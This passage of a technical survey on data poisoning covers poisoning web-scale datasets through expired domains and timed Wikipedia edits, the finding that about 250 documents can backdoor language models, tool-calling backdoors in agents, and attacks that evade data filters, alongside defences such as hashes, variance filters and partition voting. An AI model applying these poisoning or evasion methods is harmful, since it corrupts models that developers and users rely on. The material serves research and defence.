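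LAION-400M lists about 408 million images, and 0.71% of them were on expired domains. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each collection they studied for $60 a year or less. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. Even a new list is vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

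The researchers bought some of these domains and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they served no images. To estimate the damage, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. They left the captions unchanged because an attacker who owns a domain cannot change them. The model misclassified a chosen image as the attacker wanted in 60% of trials. When the goal was to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

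Such an attacker can read the published list before buying any domains, and so can know much of the training sample without insider access. The attacker can choose only among images on domains that happen to be for sale, so the attack resembles strong malicious noise more than nasty noise.

The second way in exploits the timing of snapshots. Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live pages and offers them regular copies instead. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a copy made during those minutes keeps it permanently. The English Wikipedia starts a copy on the 1st and 20th of each month and works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker can therefore estimate when it will reach a given article:

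time of copy ≈ start of this snapshot + (time of the article's last copy − start of the last snapshot).

These predictions were usually accurate to within about 30 minutes. About a third of the reversions in the edit history took more than an hour, so a well-timed edit would often survive long enough. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles, and into a median of 8.2% of articles across about 35 other languages. They made no edits themselves, and expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

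After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six of the ten original collections published a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if the file changes at all) for each image. The researchers also added an option to the most popular download program that rejects any image with the wrong hash. This stops the first attack completely but also discards many images. Of the 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hash. Most of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Three collections released after the first version of the paper came without hashes.

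For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day so that editors' corrections can be added to it. They estimated that a one-day delay would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report any change to the snapshots. General web crawls are harder to protect because nobody has a trusted original to compare the pages with.

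### 250 documents

Until 2025, most research on poisoning language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so this assumption makes them look harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

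The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to get the most from a computing budget. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

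Each poisoned document starts with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The researchers chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They measured perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

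The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. In the 250-document runs, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was vulnerable even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model.

Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, adding a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to answer harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the success rate.

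The number of poisoned examples an attack needs can vary. It rose when the researchers packed many of them into the same training step. They suspect that success depends on how many separate steps include poisoned examples. Further training on clean text also weakened the German backdoor, and how quickly it did so depended on how they had mixed the data.

### Counts and shares as budgets

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The share this represents depends on the model:

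| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| 250 documents as a share of the data | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents in 0.1% of the data | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |
| Documents in 0.001% of the data | About 71 | About 1,550 |

If a developer tests a small model against an attacker who controls 0.001% of the data, the attacker has about 71 documents. That is fewer than the 100 that failed, so the model appears safe. For the larger model, the same percentage gives the attacker more than six times as many documents as the attack needs.

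A percentage can also make an attack look less practical than it is. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoor research usually poisons 5% of the data or less, because an outsider can influence only a little of it. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 5% would be almost eight million documents of this length. Few attackers could place that many, but one person could write 250 web pages, or edit 250 Wikipedia articles shortly before a snapshot. The documents would still have to get past the developer's filters.

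Clean text probably offers so little protection because it does not contain the trigger, so adding more of it does not teach the model to stop responding to the trigger with gibberish. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. The proportion of poisoned examples is still the right measure when genuine examples contradict the false ones. For example, the more genuine business email the training data contains, the harder it is for an attacker to make a spam filter block all business email.

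*SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly call a tool, using 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor took hold, and their share of the data determined whether it stayed hidden. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, or with 750 when they made up 49% of the data, but it usually did with about 1,000 or more. When at most half the data was poisoned, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When more than half was poisoned, the model could start to misbehave without the trigger, which makes the backdoor easy to catch.

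### What the 250 documents do not settle

Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They did not test whether the backdoors survive the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful and safe assistant, or whether a complicated behaviour needs more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point, that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data. It treats the result as a reason to take poisoning more seriously, but not as proof that 250 documents could make a leading model leak its user's files.

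The 750 examples in *SilentCall* suggest that the number needed depends on the behaviour, but they come from fine-tuning and are not directly comparable with web documents.

There is now stronger evidence that backdoors can survive later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then turned them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The second phase used only clean data, in three stages: imitation of good examples, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The backdoors survived all three. However, the researchers set the amount of poison as a share of the training data, so this result does not show that a backdoor from a few hundred documents would last as long.

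### When the attacker knows the test input

Learning theorists study the extreme case of targeted poisoning, called instance-targeted poisoning, in which the adversary knows exactly which input the model will have to classify. A training sample S of n examples and a test example (x, y) are drawn from the same distribution. The adversary sees both and replaces up to ηn of the training examples. The learner trains on the corrupted sample S′ without knowing the target, then labels x.

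The difference from untargeted poisoning lies in when the adversary has to settle on S′. Let h_S′ be the model that the learner obtains from S′. The two risks are

untargeted risk = E over S of [max over S′ of Pr over (x, y) of (h_S′(x) ≠ y)],

targeted risk = Pr over S and (x, y) of [some S′ gives h_S′(x) ≠ y],

where S′ may differ from S in at most ηn examples. An untargeted adversary needs one corrupted sample that causes many mistakes. A targeted adversary can prepare a different one for each test input.

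Suppose a filter trains on 10,000 emails and the adversary may change 1% of them (100 emails). Twenty small suppliers each send 0.5% of the mail, or about 50 emails, and one large customer sends the rest. Each supplier's mail is either all ham or all spam, and knowing one supplier's label doesn't help predict another's.

An untargeted adversary with 100 changes can relabel half of the emails from four suppliers who together send 2% of the mail. That 2% is the 2η limit for nasty noise.

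A targeted adversary waits to see who sent the test email. If it came from a small supplier, the adversary relabels all 50 or so of that supplier's emails, which is fewer changes than the adversary is allowed. A filter that trusts the labels then gets the test email wrong. This works for any of the twenty suppliers, so the filter is wrong on all the mail they send, which is 10% of the total. A filter that distrusts labels on rare mail has to guess, and it is wrong on about half of the suppliers' mail, or 5% of all mail.

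Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, turned this idea into a general result. If some rule in the class that the learner considers is always right, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee is

Θ(η · d),

meaning that it is proportional to η times d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible combination. In the example, d is 21, one for each sender. The untargeted limit does not grow with d because that adversary has to divide its budget among the rare inputs. The constants are far from exact. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the error need not exceed 42ηd and that it can be forced up to ηd/32, or to 1% if that is smaller. For a large neural network, d is so big that the upper limit exceeds 100% and promises nothing.

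Their learner splits the training data into about 7ηn groups, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. With 100,000 examples and η = 0.1%, there are 700 groups of about 143 examples. The adversary can change 100 examples, so it can affect at most 100 of the 700 models. If d is 3, a good learner trained on a clean group of this size has an average error of at most about 2%. The chance that a sixth or more of the clean models are wrong about a random test input is then at most six times that, or about 12.5%. If fewer than a sixth are wrong, then fewer than a third of all the models are wrong even after the attack, and the vote is correct.

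The vote also provides a certificate for each answer. If 600 models vote "ham" and 100 vote "spam", the adversary must change 250 votes to force a tie. Each changed vote requires changing at least one example in a different group, so changing 249 examples cannot alter the answer. This holds for any input, including one with a trigger, although the original answer may be wrong.

### Small and vanishing budgets

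*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) proves that if the adversary's share of the data shrinks as the data grows, any class that is learnable without an attack is still learnable with one. The simplest method is to train on a small random part of the data. If an adversary can change 100 of a million examples and the learner picks 100 at random, the chance of picking even one bad example is at most 1%. This method requires that the adversary cannot predict which examples the learner will pick, but a voting scheme removes that requirement.

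A fixed number of poisoned documents, such as 250, makes up a smaller share of a data set as the data set grows. The theorem therefore implies that the near-constant number results from how developers train language models rather than from a limit on learning from poisoned data. But the theorem concerns classifiers, and its average guarantee covers ordinary test inputs, which do not contain triggers. Its methods would also be hard to apply to a language model, because they use only a small part of the data or divide it among many separate models.

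Gao and colleagues show that a learner can do much worse if the adversary's share of the training data stays constant, however small. Their example uses linear classifiers, with inputs on two circles, one for each class. The adversary flips the labels on a short arc around the target and on the matching arc of the other circle. The corrupted sample then looks exactly like a clean sample from a different linear rule. A learner that becomes arbitrarily accurate on clean data has to learn that rule, and so gets the target wrong. The adversary can do this wherever the target lies, which drives the error close to 100%.

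This is consistent with the guarantee of 42ηd because the voting learner ignores details that small. The flipped arcs contain about 2η/3 of the data and each group has only about 1/(7η) examples, so about nine groups in ten contain no flipped examples. But the learner would also miss a genuine exception of the same size, so its error on clean data may not fall to zero however much data it gets. A developer has to decide in advance how large a poisoned share to tolerate.

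All of these results assume that a perfect rule exists. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies noisy problems, where even the best rule makes mistakes. The simplest such problem is to predict a coin toss after seeing earlier tosses of the same coin. With a fair coin and 10,000 tosses, the number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000. An adversary who knows the next toss can almost always make the majority disagree with it by changing about 100 of the earlier tosses, or 1%. A learner that always predicts the majority result is then wrong nearly every time, rather than half the time without an attack.

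The remedy is to predict at random, with the probability of predicting heads rising gradually as the share of heads rises. It must still rise fast enough for the learner to recognise a clearly biased coin. Suppose the learner has to go from almost always predicting tails at 40% heads to almost always predicting heads at 60%. An adversary who can move the share by one point in either direction can move it across a tenth of that range, which somewhere in the range changes the probability by about ten percentage points. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that, in general, the lowest extra error a learner can guarantee is about √(dη), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With d = 1 and η = 1%, this is 10%, compared with 1% for ηd.

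They also prove that the adversary gains nothing from seeing the learner's random numbers before corrupting the data, if the learner uses them in the right way. The adversary must choose the data distribution before the learner draws these numbers, so it cannot tailor the distribution to them.

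## Filters for poisoned data and attackers who know the filter

Developers can try to find poisoned examples and remove them before training, which researchers call data sanitisation. Most filters score each example by how unusual it is and discard those with the highest scores. Filtering can work well against an attacker who doesn't expect it, because the most damaging poison is often unusual. But an attacker who knows the filter can run it on the poisoned examples in advance and use only those that pass.

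### Poison just inside the boundary

Suppose a filter uses one number for each email, scaled so that genuine emails have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and discards any email more than three standard deviations from the mean. It would remove an email with a value of 1,000, but an attacker could send many emails with a value of 2.9, which would all stay in the training data and raise the average.

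The filter also has to estimate the mean and standard deviation from data that already contains the poison. If a share η of the data is poison, and all of it has the value x, then the poison lies

(1 − η)x / √((1 − η) + η(1 − η)x²)

estimated standard deviations from the estimated mean. However large x is, this stays below √((1 − η)/η). With 10% poison the limit is exactly 3, so the filter never removes the poison. A value of 1,000, for example, raises the mean to 100 and the standard deviation to about 300, which leaves the poison just under three standard deviations away. With 3% poison the limit is about 5.7. The filter then catches distant poison, but the attacker can use values of up to about 3.6 instead of 3.

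Clustered poison also gets past filters that look for isolated examples. Such a filter might measure the distance from each example to its fifth-nearest neighbour. For thirty identical poisoned emails, that distance is zero, so they look like the most ordinary emails in the data.

Distance becomes even less informative when examples have many features. With 10,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical genuine example is about √10,000 = 100 from the centre, because many small deviations add up. The filter has to accept examples that far away. An attacker can therefore place a poisoned example 100 standard deviations from the mean on one feature and at the mean on all the others, and it will be no farther from the centre than a typical genuine example.

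Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* how much damage such attacks can do. They looked for the poisoned examples that would most increase the trained model's error while still passing the filter. Solving this exactly takes a lot of computation because each candidate set of poisoned examples produces a different model, so they developed three approximate methods. They also placed the poisoned examples close together.

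They tested these attacks on five kinds of filter, including ones based on nearest neighbours, on the model's loss on each example, and on the main directions in which the data varies. The attacker could add 3% poison:

| Task | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison, despite filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting spam | 3% | 24% |
| Judging whether film reviews are positive | 12% | 29% |

The same kinds of filter had defeated every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tried, none of which attempted to evade them.

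Most of this damage is avoidable in principle. If a perfect rule exists, the best possible learner can limit its error to about 3% under 3% malicious noise. But finding that learner may take an impractical amount of computation.

### Poison that survives a filter built to catch it

With language models, poisoned examples may not look unusual. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on fine-tuning data, the examples that developers use to adapt a trained model. The researchers secretly instruct one model, the teacher, to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer briefly. The teacher then answers tens of thousands of ordinary prompts. The researchers delete every answer that hints at the target, using about 100 word patterns and another language model as a judge.

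The remaining data looks like short answers. For instance, when asked to explain what an API is, the teacher replies "A software intermediary." Yet other models trained on these answers start to favour the target, even if a different company built them. The researchers measure this by asking a model 50 variants of "Name your favourite ___" and counting how often it names the target.

They tried eleven defences, including a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. They gave some of the others information that no real defender would have. One judge received a full description of the attack and its target, and one classifier was trained on labelled samples of the actual poison. The word-frequency filters and judges found less than 6% of the poisoned examples and flagged a similar share of clean ones. On a standard backdoor data set, the same kinds of filter caught every poisoned example.

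The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on the remaining data:

| Target | 10% removed at random | Filtered by the informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Paraphrasing was more effective than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call even the strongest defences' effects marginal. On the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, it reduced the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%, though the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. On the same model, the classifier trained on real poison stopped the Stalin attack completely and left the others at 34% to 56%.

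The judge did poorly partly because the attackers in the experiment had used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to clean their data, deleting every answer in which it detected any sign of the target. The defender's judge therefore received only examples that the model had already passed. The tactic is realistic, since an attacker can usually buy access to the same judge, but a different judge might do better. The shared model doesn't explain why paraphrasing and the other types of filter also failed.

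The attack also requires far more control than most poisoners have. In the main experiments every example is poisoned, so a filter that removes 6% of them leaves a data set that is still entirely poisoned. Success depends on the proportion of poisoned examples, unlike in the experiments where about 250 documents were enough. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. The attack suits someone who supplies a whole data set, and it would probably not work for an outsider who can add only a few hundred documents.

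### Attackers who do not know which filter they face

Hiding the choice of filter may not help much. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) tested this on regression models, which predict a number, such as a measure of wear in an aircraft engine. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence. The attacker chooses poison that balances increasing the model's squared error against staying hard to detect.

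These attacks bypassed the leading defences without being tailored to any one of them. In some cases the defended model did worse than one with no defence. This can happen if a filter keeps the poisoned examples and discards genuine ones that look more unusual.

Poisoned examples that are made harder to detect each do less damage, so the attacker needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this is feasible when the data comes from many identical sensors, since they all share the same weaknesses. They also criticise most existing defences for assuming that the defender knows what share of the data is poisoned. If the defender's estimate is wrong, the filter can make the model worse even when the data is clean.

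The attacker in this experiment knows the training data, so the results do not show what a complete outsider could do. But they suggest that an attacker can defeat many filters by exploiting their shared assumption that poison looks different from genuine data.

### A reference set as a secret key

In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) propose a filter that depends on information the attacker cannot have when preparing the poison. After collecting the training data, the defender asks an expert to inspect some of it. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, the filter needs only 22 verified examples: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

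A separate neural network measures how similar each remaining image is to these 22. The filter then calculates

score(x) = [sum over poisoned references j of exp(τ · s(x, j))] / [sum over all references j of exp(τ · s(x, j))],

where s is the similarity, with a maximum of 1, and τ controls how much the closest references dominate. It removes an image if its score is at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisoned references. If its similarity to each clean reference is 0.5, it scores 0.67 and the filter removes it. If that similarity is 0.6, it scores 0.42 and stays.

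In the tests, 500 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned. Against attacks that aim at a single image, the filter detected at least 480 of the poisoned images on average and discarded no more than 2% of the data. The most effective of these attacks succeeded in at least 95% of trials without a defence and in none with the filter. The filter was less effective against backdoors, whose success rates fell from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

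Han and colleagues did not test an attack designed against their filter. They argue that even an attacker who knows the similarity network cannot know which examples the expert will verify. Their argument therefore depends on this reference set staying secret, and they make no claim about an attacker who knows it.

The set partly qualifies as a secret by the standards of Carlini and colleagues. An attacker cannot learn it in advance, because the defender chooses it after the poison is in place. The defender can also replace it, but only by inspecting more images. One image in 100 was poisoned in these tests, so an inspector who made no mistakes would have to check about 200 random images to find two poisoned ones. In an earlier study that Han and colleagues cite, professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were unchanged. At that rate, the defender would have to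 check more than 1,400 images and might verify some poisoned ones as clean.

More seriously, the secret protects very little. Changing a good key changes how a system behaves. But if the 500 poisoned images are all alike, almost any two of them produce the same filter, so an attacker does not need to know which two the expert found. An attacker with a copy of the training data could also sample thousands of possible reference sets and design poison that passes most of the resulting filters. Attacks on randomised image defences work similarly, by averaging over the noise.

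The attacker could instead make the poisoned images more varied, so that the two the expert finds reveal little about the other 498. Han and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy doesn't prevent this, because varying the images targets the assumption that poisoned examples resemble each other. More varied images might each contribute less to the attack. The filter's value depends on how much effectiveness the attacker would lose, which is still unknown.

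### A defence that reports surviving adaptive attacks

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests its defence against attackers who know about it. The defence relies on a network usually learning a trigger faster than it learns to recognise real objects, because the trigger looks similar in every poisoned image. The developer adds a small second branch to the network as a decoy. Extra terms in the training loss separate what the two branches learn, so that the small one learns the backdoor and the main one learns the genuine task. After training, the developer deletes the small branch.

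Against ten ordinary backdoor attacks, this reduced the success rate to around 1% or less in most cases. The three adaptive attacks did little better:

| What the attacker tries to do | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Make the poison slow to learn | 99.99% | 0% |
| Keep the small branch from learning the poison | 99.84% | 0.01% |
| Make poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network | 80.84% | 1.90% |

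The attacks target the right assumptions but are weak. The attacker optimises the triggers on a substitute network, using three gradient steps per image and ten passes over the data. By comparison, Athalye and colleagues used at least 100 steps in their work on evasion. None of the three attacks simulates the extra loss terms that separate the branches, although an attacker who knows the defence could include them.

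Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to the triggers carrying over poorly to a newly trained network. If so, the triggers might fail even without the defence. The success rates without it appear to come from the attacker's substitute network, so they don't settle the question. The second attack also missed its intermediate goal, because the small branch still learned the poison early in training. A stronger attacker would optimise the triggers on many networks with different starting weights and run the whole defence on each.

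The paper's other experiments show where such an attacker might begin. The small branch normally has two blocks of layers. With one or three blocks, two of the ordinary attacks succeeded 65% to 86% of the time, up from about 1%. An attacker could therefore look for triggers too complex for a branch of the usual size. The researchers suggest adjusting the branch when new attacks appear, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure whether the adjustment worked.

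The defence may still be useful, since it stops many known attacks with little loss of accuracy. But these tests don't give a good estimate of how well it would work against a determined attacker.

### A filter with a proof

Some filters come with a guarantee that covers every attacker within a stated budget. The simplest estimate the mean of a data set in which an adversary has corrupted a share η of the examples. They work even under "nasty noise", where the adversary sees the whole data set before choosing which examples to replace and what to replace them with. The first fast methods that remain accurate with many features date from 2016.

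Suppose that each example has d features, and that the genuine examples have a variance of at most 1 in every direction. A direction here can be a single feature or any weighted combination of features. The ordinary average is useless, because one sufficiently extreme example can move it anywhere. A natural alternative is to take the median of each feature separately. For bell-shaped data, an adversary with 1% of the examples can shift each median by about 0.01 standard deviations. This is tiny, but the same poisoned examples can be too high on every feature at once. With 10,000 features, the total error is about

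√(10,000 × 0.01²) = 0.01 × √10,000 = 1.

In general it is of order η√d, so it grows with the number of features.

A better filter uses the fact that poison cannot move the mean far in any direction without increasing the variance in that direction. To shift the mean by Δ, a share η of poisoned examples has to lie about Δ/η away on average. They then add about

η · (Δ/η)² = Δ²/η

to the variance. With 1% poison, a shift of 1 adds about 100 to a variance that should be at most 1, which is easy to see. A shift of 0.1 adds only about 1 and could go unnoticed.

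The filter repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the mean of the remaining examples and their variance in every direction.
2. Find the direction in which the variance is greatest.
3. If that variance is small, for example below a fixed limit of a few units, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, score each example by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, remove examples with high scores, and return to step 1.

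The earlier example with 10,000 features shows why this works. The attacker placed the poison 100 standard deviations out on one feature, where a filter based on total distance could not detect it. If 1% of the data is poisoned, the mean on that feature shifts by 1 and the variance rises to about 100. The poison accounts for about 98% of the total score, so if the filter removes examples at random with probabilities proportional to their scores, about 98 of the first 100 it removes are poisoned. Whenever the variance is too high, the filter removes more poison than genuine data on average.

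When the filter stops, the variance is small in every direction, so the remaining poison cannot have shifted the mean by much more than √η in any of them:

| Estimate of the mean | Order of the error | With η = 1% and d = 10,000, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | No limit | No limit |
| Median of each feature | η√d | 1 |
| Variance filter | √η | 0.1 |

The filter's advantage over the medians depends on the number of features. With 1% poison, their bounds are equal at about 100 features, and with fewer features the medians may do better.

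An attacker who knows this filter can still place poison just inside its boundary, but unlike ordinary outlier removal, this filter limits the total damage. Poison that does a lot of harm has to produce a large variance in some direction, and the filter checks the direction with the largest variance each time. Spreading the poison over many directions does not help, because the combined shift still has a single direction.

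The guarantee assumes that the filter has roughly d/η examples, or about a million here, to estimate the variances well enough, and that the genuine data has limited variance. If a small supplier's emails look very different from everyone else's, they can produce a large variance by themselves, and the filter may remove them as poison.

### From averages to trained models

At each step, most training algorithms calculate the gradient of the loss on every example and move the weights against the average gradient. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) use this averaging in *Sever*, which applies the variance filter to the gradients instead of the examples.

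The developer trains a model on all the data and calculates the gradient of each example's loss at the final weights. The filter subtracts the average gradient from each of these, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, and scores each example by the squared component of its centered gradient along that direction. It then removes the examples with the highest scores, and the developer retrains the model. They repeat these steps until no example has a suspicious score.

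Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples are poisoned. Training stops when the average gradient is zero, so if each poisoned example has a gradient of +99 in some direction, the other 990 might each have a gradient of −1. The average does not reveal the attack because the gradients cancel, but their squares are all positive and add up. The 10 poisoned examples contribute about 98,000 to the sum of squares, and the 990 genuine ones contribute 990.

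This approach can find ordinary-looking examples that affect training, and it ignores strange ones that don't. If the genuine gradients have limited variance in every direction, training ends at weights where the average gradient on genuine data is zero to within an error of order √η. For models with a single best solution, such as many linear ones, this can guarantee that the loss is close to the lowest possible. For a neural network, it shows only that small changes to the weights would barely reduce the loss.

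*Sever* reports a test error of 7.4% for a spam classifier when 1% of the data was poisoned, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% with other data filters. The error without poison was 3%, so the guarantee doesn't mean that filtering restores the original accuracy. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues doubt that real data satisfies the assumptions behind such proofs when attackers try to avoid detection.

Nor does the guarantee rule out a targeted attack, because it concerns only the average loss.

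### Voting among separately trained models

The voting method that Hanneke and colleagues analysed trains a separate model on each group of training examples. It can protect individual predictions without identifying the poisoned examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* discusses a version for neural networks called deep partition aggregation.

Suppose that 250 models vote on an email, and that 150 of them label it ham and 100 label it spam. Each added example can change at most one vote, which reduces the lead of 50 by two:

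| Poisoned examples added | Worst possible vote | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 to 100 | Ham |
| 10 | 140 to 110 | Ham |
| 24 | 126 to 124 | Ham |
| 25 | 125 to 125 | No longer certain |

Adding any 24 examples therefore cannot change the answer "ham". An attacker who knows how the developer assigns examples to groups can target a different model with each added example, but the certificate already covers that case.

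The assignment has to depend only on the example itself. A developer might calculate a short code from the text of each email and use it to pick the group. If the developer instead sorted all the emails and cut the list into 250 parts, one extra email could shift others across the boundaries and affect many models. When content determines the group, replacing an email can change two groups, because the old email leaves one and the new email may join another, so the same vote is safe against 12 replacements.

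The main drawback of deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, is lower accuracy. With 250 groups, each model is trained on only 200 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, or about 20 from each class. Levine and Feizi reported an accuracy of about 56% with 250 models and 70% with 50, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network. More groups do not always give stronger certificates, because the predictions of less accurate models differ more often, so the winning class leads by fewer votes.

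Training the 250 models need not take much longer than training one, since together they still process each example only once per pass. But the developer has to store all 250 and run every one of them for each prediction.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes that no method can tolerate much more poisoning than voting does. Under the conjecture, a learner that needs n clean examples to be accurate can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. If 200 photographs were enough for an accurate model, a data set of 50,000 could withstand on the order of 250 poisoned photographs. Voting reaches this order because the developer can form N/n groups and tolerate changes to somewhat less than half of them. The paper proves the conjecture in several cases.

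Kearns and Li's matching argument shows why the limit is plausible. If a supplier sends one in every 200 emails, a data set of 50,000 emails contains about 250 from that supplier, and an attacker can cancel them out with 250 mislabelled copies.

The conjecture also suggests that learners that need less data would improve the defence. If a learner needs half as many examples, the developer can train twice as many accurate models on the same data and tolerate about twice as much poison.

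For language models the method remains impractical. To certify an answer against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 501 models, and all of them would have to agree. Souly and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens. Dividing these among 501 models leaves about 520 million tokens each, enough for a model with only 26 million parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

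## When an attacker gains little from seeing the sample

Guarantees against a sample-adaptive adversary, who has read the training sample, are harder to prove than guarantees against an oblivious one, who has not. Blanc, Lange and colleagues asked whether the easier kind is enough, that is, whether every algorithm that withstands an oblivious adversary has a version that withstands a sample-adaptive adversary who can make the same kinds of change. In 2022 they proved this for two important cases and conjectured that it holds generally. Blanc and Valiant proved the general result in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2026).

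### One budget for two adversaries

A fair comparison gives both adversaries the same power to corrupt examples. Blanc and Valiant define this power with a cost function ρ(x, y) for replacing example x with example y. Leaving an example unchanged has zero cost, and changes with infinite cost are not allowed. For both adversaries, the average cost per example can be at most 1.

The sample-adaptive adversary sees the sample x₁, …, xₙ and may replace it with any x′₁, …, x′ₙ for which

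(1/n) · [ρ(x₁, x′₁) + … + ρ(xₙ, x′ₙ)] ≤ 1.

Under nasty noise, each replacement uses 1/η units of the adversary's budget, which has one unit per email in the sample. If η is 5%, each replacement uses 20 units, so with a sample of 1,000 emails the adversary can replace 50 emails.

The oblivious adversary replaces the distribution D with another distribution D′. It may choose any D′ for which there is a way to draw a genuine example x from D and a corrupted example x′ from D′ as a pair, such that

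E[ρ(x, x′)] ≤ 1.

At a price of 20, x and x′ differ at most 5% of the time. In effect, the adversary chooses a rule for corrupting each possible email before the sample exists, and the rule is then applied to each email separately. The rule may involve chance.

Different prices produce different kinds of corruption:

| Corruption | Price of a change | Possible values per example (d) |
|---|---|---|
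| Replace examples with anything (nasty noise) | 1/η | All possible examples |
| Change labels only | 1/η for a new label, infinite for a new input | 2, if there are two labels |
| Remove examples | 1/η for a removal, infinite for anything else | 2 (kept or removed) |
| Add examples | Nothing for filling slots reserved for the adversary, infinite for changing genuine examples | All possible examples |

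The number d in the last column counts the values one example can end up with, including its original value. It affects how much data the defender needs.

Suppose the attacker wants a particular outcome, such as a filter that blocks a competitor's bid. Let f(S) be 1 if training on the sample S produces this outcome, and 0 otherwise. The two adversaries then succeed with probability

oblivious: max over permitted D′ of Pr over S′ drawn from D′ of [f(S′) = 1],

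sample-adaptive: Pr over S drawn from D of [some permitted S′ gives f(S′) = 1].

An algorithm is safe from the oblivious adversary if, for every permitted corruption, it works with high probability over the sample. It is safe from the sample-adaptive adversary if, with high probability over the sample, it works for every permitted corruption at once. The definitions differ only in the order of the two conditions, but the second can be much harder to satisfy. Each corruption may succeed on only a few samples, so an adversary who must choose one before seeing the sample will probably fail. But if there are enough corruptions, almost every sample may be vulnerable to at least one of them, and an adversary who sees the sample can pick that one.

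### A million coin flips

Blanc, Lange and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm that counts the heads in a series of fair coin flips and answers "yes" if the number is divisible by 100. With a million flips, the number of heads is usually within 1,000 of 500,000. About one in a hundred numbers in this range is divisible by 100, so the algorithm answers "yes" about 1% of the time.

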